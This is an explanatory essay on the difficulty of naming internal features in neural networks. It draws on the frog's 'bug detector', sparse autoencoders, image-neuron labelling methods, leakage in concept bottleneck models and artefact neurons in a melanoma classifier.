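# Risks of naming internal features in models that do not use language

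## What a feature name claims and how features get named

Interpretability research studies what happens inside a trained neural network between its input and its output. A common method is to pick out one number that the network computes, observe how it varies across inputs, and name it. Much of this work concerns language models, but researchers have also applied the method to networks that process images, proteins, DNA, cells, weather and robot motion. They have reported internal features for tropical cyclones, viral DNA inside bacterial genomes, and a robot's grasp.

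These networks are not trained to describe what they compute in words. A feature's name comes from a person who looked at examples, a database compiled by specialists, or a language model asked for a description. Any of these can produce a name that is too broad or too narrow, or one that fits the examples only by accident.

### The frog's bug detector

The difficulty of naming features is older than artificial neural networks. *What the Frog's Eye Tells the Frog's Brain* (Lettvin, Maturana and colleagues, 1959) describes recordings from single fibres in the frog's optic nerve. The researchers placed an aluminium hemisphere in front of the frog's eye and used a magnet on the outside to move small objects over its inner surface. Most of the fibres fell into four groups, one of which they called "net convexity detectors". These fibres responded when a small dark object, three degrees of visual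 angle or less, moved through their patch of the visual field. They did not respond to a straight edge crossing the same patch, and they responded little or not at all to a pattern of dots that moved as a whole.

The best-known test used a large colour photograph of flowers and grass, taken from a frog's point of view. The experimenters got no response when they waved the photograph in front of the eye, but an excellent one when they moved a fly-sized object across it. The response disappeared when they fixed the object to the photograph and moved the two together. At the end of the paper, they admit that they "have been tempted" to call these fibres "bug perceivers".

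The name stuck, and Heeger's *Perception Lecture Notes* (2003), from New York University, present the experiment under the title "Bug Detectors". According to Mollon's *The Feature Detector* (1977), the physiologist Horace Barlow had already noted in 1953 that cells of this kind could serve a frog as "fly detectors". But in a 1964 paper on the rabbit's retina, Barlow and two co-authors broadly agreed with Lettvin's group but did "not feel happy with the names they give their units" (quoted in Improbable Research's *Other-name calling by scientists*, 2014).

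The 1959 paper itself gives reasons to doubt the name. A frog will leap at any small moving object, including a dangled bit of meat, and will starve when surrounded by food that doesn't move. The "bug" in the experiments was an object on a magnet, and the recordings shown in the paper used black disks and rectangles. So a small, dark, moving object was enough to make the fibre respond, even if it wasn't an insect. Mollon reports that physiologists later found cells with the same properties in the retinas of many vertebrates, including primates, which complicates the name further.

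One type of cell in the mouse retina, called W3, has been interpreted both as a detector of predators and as a detector of prey. According to a Harvard University summary of the original study, the researchers asked what natural sight would combine motion in a tiny region with a still background, and settled on a bird of prey against an empty sky. The cells fired strongly when the retina was exposed to images of birds flying overhead, and the summary describes them as possible alarm neurons. The review *Neurocircuitry of Predatory Hunting* describes the same cells as a type of "bug detector", though it adds that the evidence on their role in hunting is inadequate.

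### Why more of the same data does not help

Philosophers call this the disjunction problem, a label that goes back to Jerry Fodor. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* introduces it with a crude theory in which a mental state stands for whatever causes it. Suppose crumpled paper blowing down a street makes someone think "cat". Under the crude theory, the thought stands for "cat or crumpled paper", so the person has made no mistake. Because the theory cannot allow for mistakes, it fails to explain what the thought is about.

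Fodor used the frog to argue that knowing what a state evolved to do does not settle which description of it is right. If flies and small, dark, moving things always go together in the frog's habitat, then a mechanism that evolved to catch one evolved equally to catch the other. The choice of description still matters because it decides what counts as an error. A frog that snaps at a pellet has made a mistake if the state means "fly", but not if it means "small, dark, moving thing". Fred Dretske found the same ambiguity in bacteria that carry tiny magnets, which pull them down towards oxygen-free mud. The magnets could be described as indicating either the mud or magnetic north. If someone lures the bacteria upward with a bar magnet, the magnets are in error only under the first description.

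Later philosophers disagree about what the frog's signal stands for. Ruth Millikan holds that it stands for frog food, because snapping helped ancestral frogs only when there was food where they snapped. Karen Neander holds that it stands for something small, dark and moving, because the frog's visual system is not sensitive to nutritional value and so cannot have evolved to respond to it. The debate has extended to other animals and finer distinctions. *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things* lists prey, flying insect, small target and black dot as candidates for what one type of neuron represents.

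The kind of evidence each side uses is the part of this debate that helps with naming features. Millikan asks what the rest of the animal does with the signal, and Neander asks which properties of the stimulus can affect the signal. Neither tries to settle the question by collecting more cases where a fly passed and the cell fired.

That would not work, for a simple mathematical reason. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) shows that almost all existing methods score a description with some function *s*(*a*, *c*) of two lists. The list *a* holds the feature's value on each input in a dataset, and *c* records whether the description applies to each input. If "fly" and "small, dark, moving thing" apply to exactly the same inputs in the dataset, their lists *c* are identical, so their scores are identical too, whatever the function and however large the dataset. Separating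 them requires an input to which only one of the descriptions applies. "Small, dark, moving thing" is then a *rival name* for the fly detector, because it fits all the observed firing but predicts something different elsewhere. A black disk on a magnet is a *hard negative* for "fly", an input that resembles the named thing but lacks what makes it one.

### Neurons, units and sparse autoencoders

Lettvin's group had no choice about what to name, since a nerve fibre is a physical object. With an artificial network, the researcher must first decide which numbers to look at. Oikarinen and colleagues call any single number that depends on the network's input a *unit*. A unit can be one neuron or a direction, meaning a weighted sum of many neurons.

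Neurons are an obvious starting point, but often a poor one. *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong*, an essay on the Alignment Forum, quotes an earlier paper saying it would be "very convenient" if each neuron in an image classifier fired only for one visual feature, such as the colour red or a dog's snout. Many neurons instead respond to several unrelated things, and MacMillan and Ouellette (2025), in *Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model*, give these "polysemantic" neurons as the reason much of the field moved on to studying combinations of neurons.

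The usual tool for finding such combinations is the *sparse autoencoder* (SAE), a small second network that researchers train on the internal activity of the first. Write **v** for the values of all the neurons in one layer, at one position in the input: a word, a DNA base, a point on a weather map. The SAE approximates **v** as a weighted sum:

**v** ≈ α₁**w**₁ + α₂**w**₂ + … + αₙ**w**ₙ + **b**

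Each **w** is a fixed pattern of neuron activity, and together these patterns form the *dictionary*. The offset **b** is also fixed, so only the coefficients α change with the input, and nearly all of them are zero at any one time. In the version MacMillan and Ouellette used, the SAE subtracts **b** from **v**, multiplies the result by a matrix, keeps the *k* largest numbers and sets the rest to zero. Training adjusts the matrix and the dictionary so that the weighted sum comes close to the original activity. One of their SAEs for the weather model GraphCast has 4,096 dictionary entries, at most 32 of which have non-zero coefficients at any point on the map.

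Researchers usually treat one dictionary entry as one *feature* and its coefficient α as the feature's value. The feature *fires* on an input when that value exceeds a stated threshold.

Training rewards the SAE for reconstructing activity with few coefficients and makes no reference to human concepts, so the features come out as numbered columns in a matrix that somebody has to name afterwards. An SAE also returns a full dictionary for any activity it receives, including activity from a network with random weights. A feature's existence is therefore no evidence that the network learned a concept, so careful studies repeat the analysis on an untrained network as a control. The Alignment Forum essay also questions whether features are the basic units of a network's computation at all.

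### Three routes to a name

The oldest way to name a feature is to run many inputs through the network, sort them by the feature's value, and look for what the top ones have in common. Lettvin and colleagues described a similar practice, naming each type of fibre for the quality that excited it most. For features in language models, another language model now does most of this inspection. Mukherjee's blog post about the DNA model Evo 2 gives the standard example, a feature that fires on mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge, on similarly coloured bridges that people compare to it, and on a story about driving there. A language model that reads these passages can identify it as the Golden Gate Bridge feature.

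This route relies on the strongest examples, which are a small and unusual part of what the feature responds to, so the description can leave out what happens at lower values. The description can also be too vague to distinguish the feature from others. McCann (2026) reports in *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* that many distinct features in language models share the same explanation. If two such features fire differently, their shared explanation has missed the difference.

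Researchers can also work in the opposite direction, starting with a concept and searching for a feature that tracks it. Mukherjee reasons that some concepts are so useful for prediction that DNA models will learn them. For example, protein-coding DNA is organized in triplets of bases and has different statistics from the DNA around it, so a model that predicts the next base should distinguish the two. Researchers can then take known examples of each and look for the features whose average values differ most between them.

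This spares the researcher from deciphering the strongest examples, but some feature will always show the largest difference, even if none corresponds to the concept. The search also finds only what the researcher thought to look for, which gives up much of the appeal of an SAE. *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts* (2025) cites two large evaluations, both on language models, in which SAEs failed to beat simple baselines at detecting known concepts and at steering a model's output. It recommends using SAEs to discover unknown concepts instead.

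The remaining route uses an annotated database. The researcher compares every feature with every label in the database and names each feature after the label it matches best. For proteins, the labels can come from UniProt, a public database of protein annotations. For weather, MacMillan and Ouellette used a crowdsourced dataset in which people had outlined storms on maps of the atmosphere. For each feature, they trained a *probe*, a simple classifier, on that feature's value alone to estimate the probability that a point lay inside a tropical cyclone.

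A database gives each match a score, which a description written by eye lacks. But it can supply only the names it contains, so a feature that tracks something no biologist has catalogued will still have a best match and may get the name of something close to it. Checking 4,096 features against 100 labels also makes 409,600 pairs, some of which will match well by chance, so a score is stronger evidence when it comes from data that wasn't used to choose the pair. Incomplete annotations can make a match look worse than it is, because when a feature fires on a real instance that nobody has labelled, the comparison counts it as a mistake.

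### When the inputs and outputs are not words

The examples that most strongly activate a language model's feature are text, so anyone who can read can form a first opinion of the feature's name. DNA sequences cannot be read this way. Mukherjee points out that a language model cannot work out what a feature means from the bases or amino acids that activate it most strongly, and that even highly experienced biologists cannot do so without annotations. Someone who names a DNA feature is therefore comparing it with earlier human judgements about the sequence, and errors in those judgements carry over into the name.

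Physical systems add another complication, because experts may disagree about what the things to be named are. MacMillan and Ouellette observe that "concepts in language are described in language", whereas the definition of a coherent feature in a moving fluid is disputed. Some researchers define it by which parcels of fluid travel together, others by how far the description of the flow can be compressed or by how predictable the flow is. A name like "storm system" can hide a choice among these definitions, and the network's feature may fit a different one.

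Names are also harder to test in models that do not use language. To check whether a language model's feature concerns the Golden Gate Bridge or red bridges in general, a researcher can write a sentence about another red bridge and see whether the feature responds. A made-up state of the atmosphere is a less convincing test, because a weather model's response to it means little unless the state is physically plausible. Changing a feature inside the model produces maps of wind, pressure and temperature, which someone must then interpret. Images are easier because people can see what is in them, although two viewers may well describe the same picture differently.

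### Four claims in one name

A person who calls a unit a "hurricane feature" usually means several things at once:

1. The feature fires on hurricanes.
2. It fires on little else.
3. The model uses it as a representation of hurricanes.
4. All this holds beyond the data that the researcher examined.

A feature can be active mostly on examples that fit its name and still represent something else. MacMillan and Ouellette raise the possibility that a feature active mostly around hurricanes is "just thresholding vorticity at midlatitudes", that is, responding wherever the air spins fast enough in a certain band of the globe. Such a feature would be active on hurricanes in that band, and might appear to be active on little else if the dataset contained few other strong vortices there. But the model would have no separate representation of a hurricane, and anyone who relied on the name would wrongly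 expect the feature to be inactive on other strong vortices in the band and active on hurricanes outside it.

The claim that a network uses a feature needs separate evidence. Oikarinen and colleagues cover only "input-based" explanations, which describe the inputs that make a unit fire, and not explanations of how the unit affects the output. A feature can track hurricanes closely yet have no effect on the network's later layers. To test for an effect, researchers set the feature to zero (*ablation*) or raise and lower it (*steering*) while the model runs, then see what changes in the output. Joshi and colleagues, in a February 2026 paper on causal claims in interpretability, warn that researchers sometimes treat associations as causal evidence. Being able to read a property from a network's activity does not show that changing the activity would change the behaviour.

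If raising the feature strengthens a predicted hurricane, then the feature affects hurricanes, but it may affect every other spinning storm in the same way. So a successful intervention supports the claim about how the model uses the feature only when there is also evidence that the feature is specific to hurricanes.

### Precision, recall and a neuron for pets

The first two claims are the easiest to measure. *Recall* is the share of inputs showing the named thing on which the feature fires, and high recall supports the claim "it fires on hurricanes". *Precision* is the share of the feature's activating inputs that show the named thing, and high precision supports the claim "it fires on little else".

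Oikarinen and colleagues illustrate the two measures with six images (a dog, a cat, another dog, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo) and an imaginary neuron that fires on the first three. They use "precision" and "recall" the other way round, because they treat the name as a prediction of when the neuron will fire. The table adds F1, the harmonic mean of the two: 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall).

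| Name | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.80 |
| cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.50 |
| pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.67 |

The neuron fires on three images, and two of them show dogs, so the name "dog" has a precision of two thirds. Its recall is 1 because the neuron fires on both dog images. The name "animal" has a precision of 1 because all three images show animals, but its recall is only one half because the neuron misses three of the six animals.

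"Animal" scores as well as "pet" on precision, and "dog" and "cat" score as well on recall, so neither measure alone is enough to choose the right name. Oikarinen and colleagues describe perhaps the most common check on names drawn from a unit's strongest examples, in which people see the inputs that excite the unit most and say whether the description fits. That check measures only precision, so it cannot catch a name that is too broad. F1 picks out "pet" in this example, as does the related measure the paper uses, though these scores may not be reliable in general.

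High precision is also easier to achieve on six images, half of them pets, than on most real data. MacMillan and Ouellette had roughly 10,000 points without a tropical cyclone for every point with one. Suppose a feature fired on every cyclone point and on only one in a thousand of the others. There would be about ten false firings for each correct one, so precision would be about 0.09. Raising the threshold can only lower recall, but it often improves precision, so a study that reports a feature's behaviour only at high values may be describing a much more precise feature than the one the network uses.

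Even the perfect score for "pet" doesn't show that the name is right, because "dog or cat" fits the six images equally well. "Animal photographed indoors" might too, if the first three pictures were taken indoors. An image of a hamster would separate "pet" from "dog or cat". A wolf would be a good hard negative, since it looks like a dog but isn't a pet. Until someone tests the neuron on images like these, the choice of "pet" rests on the namer's sense of which category is natural.

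### Wishful mnemonics

The computer scientist Drew McDermott warned about names of this sort in *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity* (1976), calling them "wishful mnemonics". He was writing about hand-written programs, in which a researcher might call the main loop "UNDERSTAND". He objected that such a researcher is "(until proven innocent) merely begging the question" and may mislead many people, "most prominently himself" (a passage later quoted by Melanie Mitchell and reproduced in levon003, 2023, *wishful mnemonics*). McDermott suggested calling the loop "G0034" instead and seeing whether one could still convince anybody that G0034 implements some part of understanding.

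The remedy is easy to apply to features because each one already has a meaningless code, its number in the dictionary. Replacing the description in "the network has a neuron that recognises pets" with a number leaves only what the six images support, which is that unit 34 fired on two pictures of dogs and one of a cat, and did not fire on a bear, a monkey or a flamingo. Because of the word "pet", a reader of the original sentence would also expect the unit to fire on a hamster but not on a wolf, and would probably assume that the network treats pets differently from other animals in its output. An experimenter could check each of these expectations.

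## Image models: neurons named from the pictures that excite them

A person can judge whether a name fits a neuron in an image network by looking at the pictures that excite it. Researchers have spent about a decade automating that judgement, first by matching neurons against labelled pixels and now by having other AI models propose and test names. The names have become more specific, but they still account for only a small part of what a typical neuron does.

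### Matching neurons to labelled pixels

In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) used a calculation instead of having a person inspect examples. They assembled images labelled with 1,197 concepts, from colours and textures to objects and whole scenes. Most labels apply to individual pixels, and one pixel can have several. For example, a pixel on a black cat's leg counts as "cat", "leg" and "black".

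The networks in the study were convolutional, so each unit has a separate value at every point of a coarse grid laid over the image. The calculation for one unit runs as follows:

1. Run the whole collection through the network and find the threshold that the unit exceeds at only 0.5% of positions.
2. In each image, enlarge the grid to the size of the picture and mark the region where the unit exceeds the threshold.
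3. For each concept, count the pixels across the collection that lie in both the marked region and the labelled region. Divide by the number that lie in at least one of them.
4. Name the unit after the concept with the highest result, provided that the result is above 0.04.

The ratio in step 3 is the *intersection over union*, which is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for no overlap. A cut-off of 0.04 is low, since two regions with that score share only 4 of every 100 pixels that either covers, equivalent to an F1 of about 0.08. Scores are low partly because the threshold limits each unit to firing at only 0.5% of positions. If a colour covered a fifth of all pixels, a unit that fired only on that colour could still score no more than about 0.025. Bau and colleagues report that a different cut-off changes how many units get names but not how the networks rank. They mainly wanted to rank networks,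 and the score is better suited to that than to confirming any one name.

Online workers also checked the names. They saw 15 images, with the patches that most excited a unit highlighted, and said whether a phrase described most of those patches. For the last convolutional layer of a network that recognises places, they accepted 71% of the calculated names and 91% of names that other people had written. For the first layer, the figures were 37% and 82%. These percentages leave out units that people could not interpret consistently, which made up about a quarter of the last layer. The workers also saw only the strongest examples, so the check measured only precision.

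For one unit, the calculation produced "crosswalk" where a person had written "horizontal lines". These are rival names because they imply different responses to a window blind, although Bau and colleagues treat them as different descriptions of the same visual concept. Anyone studying how the network handles street scenes would need to know which name is right.

One experiment supports naming individual neurons. The researchers replaced the 256 neurons of the last convolutional layer with 256 random mixtures of them, which together contain exactly the same information. The number of distinct concepts that matched some unit fell by 80%. If random mixtures were as easy to name as individual neurons, the number should have stayed about the same. But the mixtures still matched a fifth as many concepts, so a match above the cut-off is weak evidence by itself.

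### Spiders and spider webs

Labelling pixels is slow, so later methods use image-text models such as CLIP instead. CLIP converts pictures and phrases into vectors (lists of numbers), and a picture gets a similar vector to a phrase that describes it. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (Dreyer, Berend and colleagues, 2025) uses CLIP to name neurons. SemanticLens takes the images that excite a neuron most (30 in the main experiments), crops each to the part relevant to the neuron, and averages the crops' CLIP vectors. It then names the neuron with the candidate phrase whose vector is closest to this average, or leaves it unnamed if no phrase is close enough.

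Anything shared by the images that most excite a neuron will affect their average, even if the neuron doesn't respond to it. *Contrastive Semantic Projection* (Bouanani, Berend and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a neuron that responds to cartons. If cats often appear in cartons, a method that uses this average may label the neuron "cat".

They also document a real case, in a sparse autoencoder trained on CLIP's activity. Nearly all the images that most excite feature 17170 contain a spider, and existing methods labelled it "spider" or "garden spider". But pictures generated from those labels did not excite the feature much. The fifth-strongest image shows a web with no spider, and pictures generated from the label "spider web" excited the feature strongly. The label "spider" would have looked almost perfectly precise if checked against the strongest images.

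The researchers found the better label with the help of similar images that do *not* excite the feature. For each of the strongest images, their method searches the dataset for the most similar picture (as judged by CLIP) on which the feature's value is below average. In the spider case these were pictures of spiders and insects without webs. The method then removes from the first picture's vector whatever it shares with the second:

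**v** = **p** − γ(**p** · **n**)**n**

Here **p** is the vector of the exciting picture and **n** is the vector of its unexciting neighbour, both of length 1. The product **p** · **n** measures how similar they are, and γ sets how much of the shared part to remove, from 0 (none) to 1 (all). If **p** mixes "carton" and "cat" while **n** is only "cat", what remains is mostly "carton". The method averages these remainders, giving more weight to the images that excite the feature most, and looks for the closest phrase as before.

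To measure the gain, Bouanani and colleagues generated pictures from each label and recorded the unit's average response as a share of its highest value on any real image. They tested 200 units in each of two image classifiers and two sparse autoencoders. With γ at 1, the new labels achieved relative gains of 14.02% over SemanticLens, 10.62% over Linear Explanations, and 6.00% over CLIP-Dissect. In ResNet-50, one of the classifiers, the score was 28% with SemanticLens and 34% with the new labels, so pictures of the named thing still left the average neuron far below its peak. Linear Explanations scored higher on another measure, the correlation between a label and a unit's values across real images. The contrast seems to help mainly in finding what drives a unit to its highest values.

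Unexciting pictures also help when a model writes the labels from scratch. In a separate experiment, the researchers showed a vision-language model nine exciting and nine unexciting pictures for each of 200 features, and asked what the first group had that the second lacked. Its 600 answers contained 529 distinct labels on average, compared with 390 when it was given only the exciting pictures, so fewer features shared a description.

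Subtraction can also remove too much. The older methods correctly labelled one feature "elephant". The neighbouring pictures that did not excite it showed other animals from the same habitat, so the subtraction removed most of what makes an elephant an animal, and the method chose "elephant tree", a plant. Setting γ to 0.5 produced "African elephant". Nobody has a principled way to choose γ, which the paper lists among the method's limitations.

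A deeper limitation is that the method can only use pictures in the dataset. If every cat in the dataset sat in a carton, every picture of a cat would excite the carton neuron, and the method could not tell whether to name it "cat" or "carton", just as "fly" and "small, dark, moving thing" cannot be told apart in the frog's habitat. Labels can also be wrong because somebody has deliberately manipulated them, which Nanfack and colleagues studied in 2024.

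### Generating the missing pictures

*LINE* (Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues, 2026) gets around the limits of a dataset by generating new pictures. The system starts with a scored list of ten labels for a neuron, made up of the five categories from the ImageNet photograph collection that excite it most and five chosen at random. A language model reads the list and proposes a new label. An image generator draws five pictures of it, the network processes them, and the neuron's average value becomes the label's score. After ten rounds, the language model proposes one more general label based on the three best so far, and the system returns the highest-scoring label.

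For one neuron, the scoreboard began with "pool table" and "dumbbell". The language model eventually proposed "weightlifting", which scored higher than either. Its final suggestion, the more general "table-based exercise", scored lower than "weightlifting". On average, a quarter of the winning labels came from the language model and were not in the starting vocabulary.

LINE does well on *CoSy* (2024), a benchmark that also uses generated pictures. One CoSy score measures how well a neuron's value separates pictures of the label from control images, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. LINE's labels average 0.95, and those of CLIP-Dissect, the next best method, average 0.84. LINE has an advantage because it chooses labels by how strongly generated pictures excite the neuron, and the benchmark used the same generator. When LINE used a different generator, its scores fell but stayed above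 those of the other methods.

They also ran a test on real images instead of generated ones, with a very different result. The correlation between a neuron's value and how well its LINE label fits the image averaged only about 0.05, though this was still the highest of the four methods they compared. Both results can be true of the same label. Pictures of weightlifting may reliably excite a neuron that also responds to many other things, and the benchmark with generated pictures counts that as success. The correlation also depends on all the images that excite the neuron without showing any weightlifting.

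LINE also reports a more direct check, which uses an image editor to remove the named object and leave the rest of the scene alone. When a volcano was removed from one picture and a steam train from another, the activations of the neurons with those labels dropped almost to zero. This is better evidence than a collection of volcano pictures because the background stays the same. However, the editor sometimes failed to remove the object or introduced visible faults, and then nobody could tell whether an unexpected result came from a wrong label or a bad edit. The check also requires a generator that can draw the named object, which Zaigrajew and colleagues expect to be an obstacle for medical and satellite images.

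### What people found when they checked 1,000 labels

Generated pictures and CLIP scores replace human judgement with another model's judgement. Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025) went back to asking people in *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*. They estimated the correlation between a neuron's value and the presence of the named thing across every image in a dataset, whereas earlier studies had shown people only the neuron's strongest examples. Their method therefore also accounts for weak responses and for images that show the named thing but don't activate the neuron.

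Measuring this exactly would mean having people look for the named thing in about 50,000 images. At three people per image and $0.004 per answer, one label would cost about $600. A random sample would be cheaper but would hardly work, because most concepts are rare, and 90 random images may not include a lizard.

To solve this, the researchers used SigLIP, an image-text model similar to CLIP, to guess roughly which images show the named thing. They then sampled more heavily from images whose guess and neuron value together suggested a large effect on the correlation. To avoid biasing the result, they gave each sampled image less weight the more likely it was to be chosen. This *importance sampling* reached the same accuracy as random sampling with about a thirtieth of the images.

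The other difficulty was that people gave wrong answers about 13% of the time in a pilot study. This is a serious problem for rare concepts. If one image in a hundred shows a lizard, a person with this error rate will report about 13 lizards that aren't there for each real one. The researchers therefore combined people's answers using Bayes' rule, starting from SigLIP's estimate of how likely each image was to show a lizard. This cut the number of answers they needed by another factor of five. Together, the two savings reduced the estimated cost of the study from about $108,000 to $720.

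For that sum, they tested five labelling methods on 100 randomly chosen neurons in each of two networks, ResNet-50 and a vision transformer. For each label, two people judged each of 90 images. The middle columns of the table give correlations based on people's answers without SigLIP's starting estimates. The last column averages these correlations with the results that used the estimates.

| Method | ResNet-50 | Vision transformer | Overall average |
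|---|---|---|---|
| Linear Explanations | 0.18 | 0.15 | 0.19 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.15 | 0.12 | 0.16 |
| MAIA | 0.12 | 0.09 | 0.12 |
| INVERT | 0.13 | 0.08 | 0.12 |
| Describe-and-Dissect | 0.16 | 0.07 | 0.12 |

Linear Explanations ranked first in both networks. This result calls for some caution because two of the study's authors had devised the method, and its winning version learns from SigLIP, which the study also used. But the method also ranked first without SigLIP's starting estimates. Oikarinen and colleagues think it did best because it fits a label to the neuron's whole range of values, whereas methods that use large language models, such as MAIA and Describe-and-Dissect, concentrate on the examples that excite the neuron most. The language models sometimes wrote very accurate and detailed descriptions, but many were too specific to cover the weaker responses, and their quality varied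 more from neuron to neuron.

Even the best labels were poor in absolute terms. A correlation of 0.19 means that the presence of the named thing in the picture accounts for less than 4% of the variation in the neuron's value. Human error explains some of this. When SigLIP replaced the human raters, the same method's scores were higher but still low, at 0.24 and 0.30 in the two networks.

Much of the remaining gap probably comes from giving each neuron a single name. Linear Explanations can also describe a neuron as a weighted sum, such as 2.7 × "dog" + 1.5 × "cat". For ResNet-50, a version of the method that uses ImageNet's own categories scored 0.18 with one concept per neuron and 0.29 with an average of 4.4 concepts. Both figures come from the automated test, since the human study covered only single names. The label "dog" beside a neuron is therefore often just the largest term in a longer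 list. Linear Explanations suggests that methods based on strongest examples might do better on sparse autoencoder features, which tend to respond to fewer unrelated things.

### Units named before training

In a *concept bottleneck model*, which Koh and colleagues described in 2020, the researchers choose the names before training, rather than after it as in the earlier examples. They train one part of the network to compute a unit for each name, and another part to make the final decision from those units alone. A model that identifies birds might have units called "has red wing" and "has hooked beak". A person who notices that the model has the wing colour wrong can correct that unit, which should make the model more likely to name the right species.

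A unit trained on examples of a concept can be named after that concept, which seems to remove the problem of finding a name, but the unit can also pick up information that its name does not mention. Papers by Margeloiu and colleagues and by Mahinpei and colleagues described this problem in 2021, and the field calls it *leakage*.

Leakage is possible because a unit's value is usually a number between 0 and 1, while its name stands for a yes or a no. Suppose that "has red wing" takes the value 0.95 for red-winged birds of one species and 0.85 for those of another. Both values count as a correct "yes", so the unit detects red wings perfectly. The rest of the model can still use the difference between the two values to tell the species apart, without using wing colour at all.

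The usual way of training these models rewards this. It minimises the sum

λ × (error on the concepts) + (error on the final answer)

where λ is a number that the researcher sets. When λ is small, extra information in the units improves the final answer at little cost. Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, show the effect in a toy problem with two concepts, where the right answer is "yes" if at least one of them is present. With λ at 0.01, the values of the unit for the first concept resembled the pattern of right answers more than the pattern of the concept it was named after.

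The usual accuracy scores can miss leakage completely. In another experiment, Parisini and colleagues trained two models on pictures of simple three-dimensional shapes, one with λ at 0.1 and the other at 0.01. Both models had an accuracy of 1.000 on the concepts and on the final answer. The researchers then replaced every unit's value with the true yes or no, which should have changed nothing because the units were already right. The first model did as well as a classifier trained on the true concepts, but the second scored 67 percentage points below such a classifier. Its final stage had learned to rely on information in the units' exact values that the true concepts did not contain.

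To measure leakage directly, they compare how much a unit reveals about the final answer with how much the true concept reveals. For concept *i* the score is

max(0, [*I*(*ĉᵢ*, *y*) − *I*(*cᵢ*, *y*)] ÷ *H*(*y*))

where *ĉᵢ* is the unit's value, *cᵢ* the true concept and *y* the final answer. *I* is mutual information, the amount that knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about the other, and *H*(*y*) is the total uncertainty about the answer. A score of 0 means that the unit gives away no more than its name would. A similar score covers what the units reveal about one another. Across eight datasets or versions of datasets, models with a higher score on the first measure also tended to lose more accuracy when given the true concepts, with correlations between 0.49 and 0.84.

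*Measuring What Matters* (2026) applies both scores to four designs. A standard bottleneck model scored 0.052 for leakage about the answer, and two designs with richer representations of each concept scored 0.098 and 0.108. The fourth scored 0.002, but only because it predicts the answer from the image and not from its concepts. Its units are accurately named, but they can't help explain the decision because they play no part in it.

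Another way to detect leakage is to shuffle the concepts, which should reduce a model to guessing if it relies on what they mean. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) uses this test on a "label-free" model, which gets its concept values from CLIP instead of human annotations. The test found strong leakage, because the final stage could predict the category from the pattern of values whatever the concepts were called. The paper's own design showed no sign of leakage.

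### What it costs to stop leakage

Researchers can rule out leakage by training the two parts separately and rounding every unit to 0 or 1 before passing it to the final stage. The drawback is that the final stage then receives only the information in the chosen concepts, and in practice a list of concepts is rarely complete. Parisini and colleagues give the example of a model that recommends cancer treatment from biopsy images, using concepts such as tumour grade. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which is not among the concepts a local biopsy supplies. A model that rounds its units cannot use that information. Without rounding, the value for tumour grade may also contain clues about whether the cancer has spread, and a doctor who corrects the grade will then change the recommendation for reasons unrelated to grade.

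Raising λ reduces leakage, but in their experiments it never eliminated it, and very high values made the final answers worse or increased leakage again. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) proposes restricting which concepts can influence one another and the answer. Other designs add a separate channel for information the named concepts leave out, so that the named units are less likely to encode it.

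Researchers disagree about whether some leakage is acceptable. *Foundations of Interpretable Models* (2025) argues that extra information about the answer can be useful if it is well controlled, but that a unit should never carry information about other concepts. A 2026 paper by Espinosa Zarlenga went further and set out conditions under which leakage would be "benign", meaning that people could still correct the units without making the answer worse. Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models*, prove that a model can come arbitrarily close to meeting these conditions and still do much worse after a correction.

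They also tested how often this happens, using photographs of 200 bird species and models with 50 named concepts plus a separate channel. They corrected the concepts one at a time, in 512 random sequences. The models had been trained with an existing remedy that rewards good answers once every concept is correct. On average, correcting all 50 concepts did slightly improve the answers, but in 91.2% of the sequences, the model did worse at some point than it had with no corrections. This matters because a busy person will correct two or three concepts and stop.

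Verghese and colleagues then added a training penalty for any single correction that makes the answer worse. The share of sequences in which true information made the answer worse at some point fell to 51.4%. The remaining harm was usually slight, and the worst harm within a sequence fell by about 93% on average. Accuracy barely changed, at 78.1%. The problem was greater when the 50 concepts left out more of what distinguishes the species.

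### Plasters and red skin in a melanoma detector

Medical images have produced some of the clearest examples of names that involve an artefact, meaning something in the picture unrelated to the disease. Sometimes the name mentions an artefact that the feature does not respond to. Bouanani and colleagues tested labels for features in a model of skin photographs, and several methods labelled one feature "trichoscopic close-up", after a technique for photographing hair and scalp. Comparison pictures that did not excite the feature showed the same technique, so the technique could not have been what excited it. The researchers' own method labelled the feature "longitudinal nail streaks".

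In other cases the network itself relies on the artefact. Dreyer and colleagues used SemanticLens to examine a network that classifies skin photographs as melanoma or not. They compared its neurons with signs that dermatologists look for, such as an irregular border or a blue-white veil, and with things that should not affect the classification. Some neurons matched the medical signs, but neuron 508 matched a blue plaster, neuron 272 reddened skin, and neuron 403 the measuring scale that doctors place beside a lesion.

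The researchers then traced how much each neuron contributed to the network's decisions. The plaster and red-skin neurons contributed strongly to the output "not melanoma", so the network used plasters as evidence against cancer. The measuring-scale neuron contributed slightly to "melanoma".

They tried two repairs. In one, they deleted the 40 neurons, out of 512 in the layer before the output, that they had labelled as artefacts. Separately, they removed the affected originals and retrained the network on pictures with artefacts pasted in at random. Both repairs slightly improved accuracy on pictures without artefacts, but only retraining made the network much less sensitive to a reddish tint. When the researchers added this tint to harmless lesions, the network with the deleted neurons still lost more than 20 percentage points of accuracy on them.

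The labels had helped the researchers find a real fault, but removing the neurons with those labels did not fix it. The deleted neurons were in the last layer before the output, so the effect of the red tint must have passed through the remaining 472, none of which had an artefact label.

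## Othello-GPT: "black and white" or "mine and theirs"

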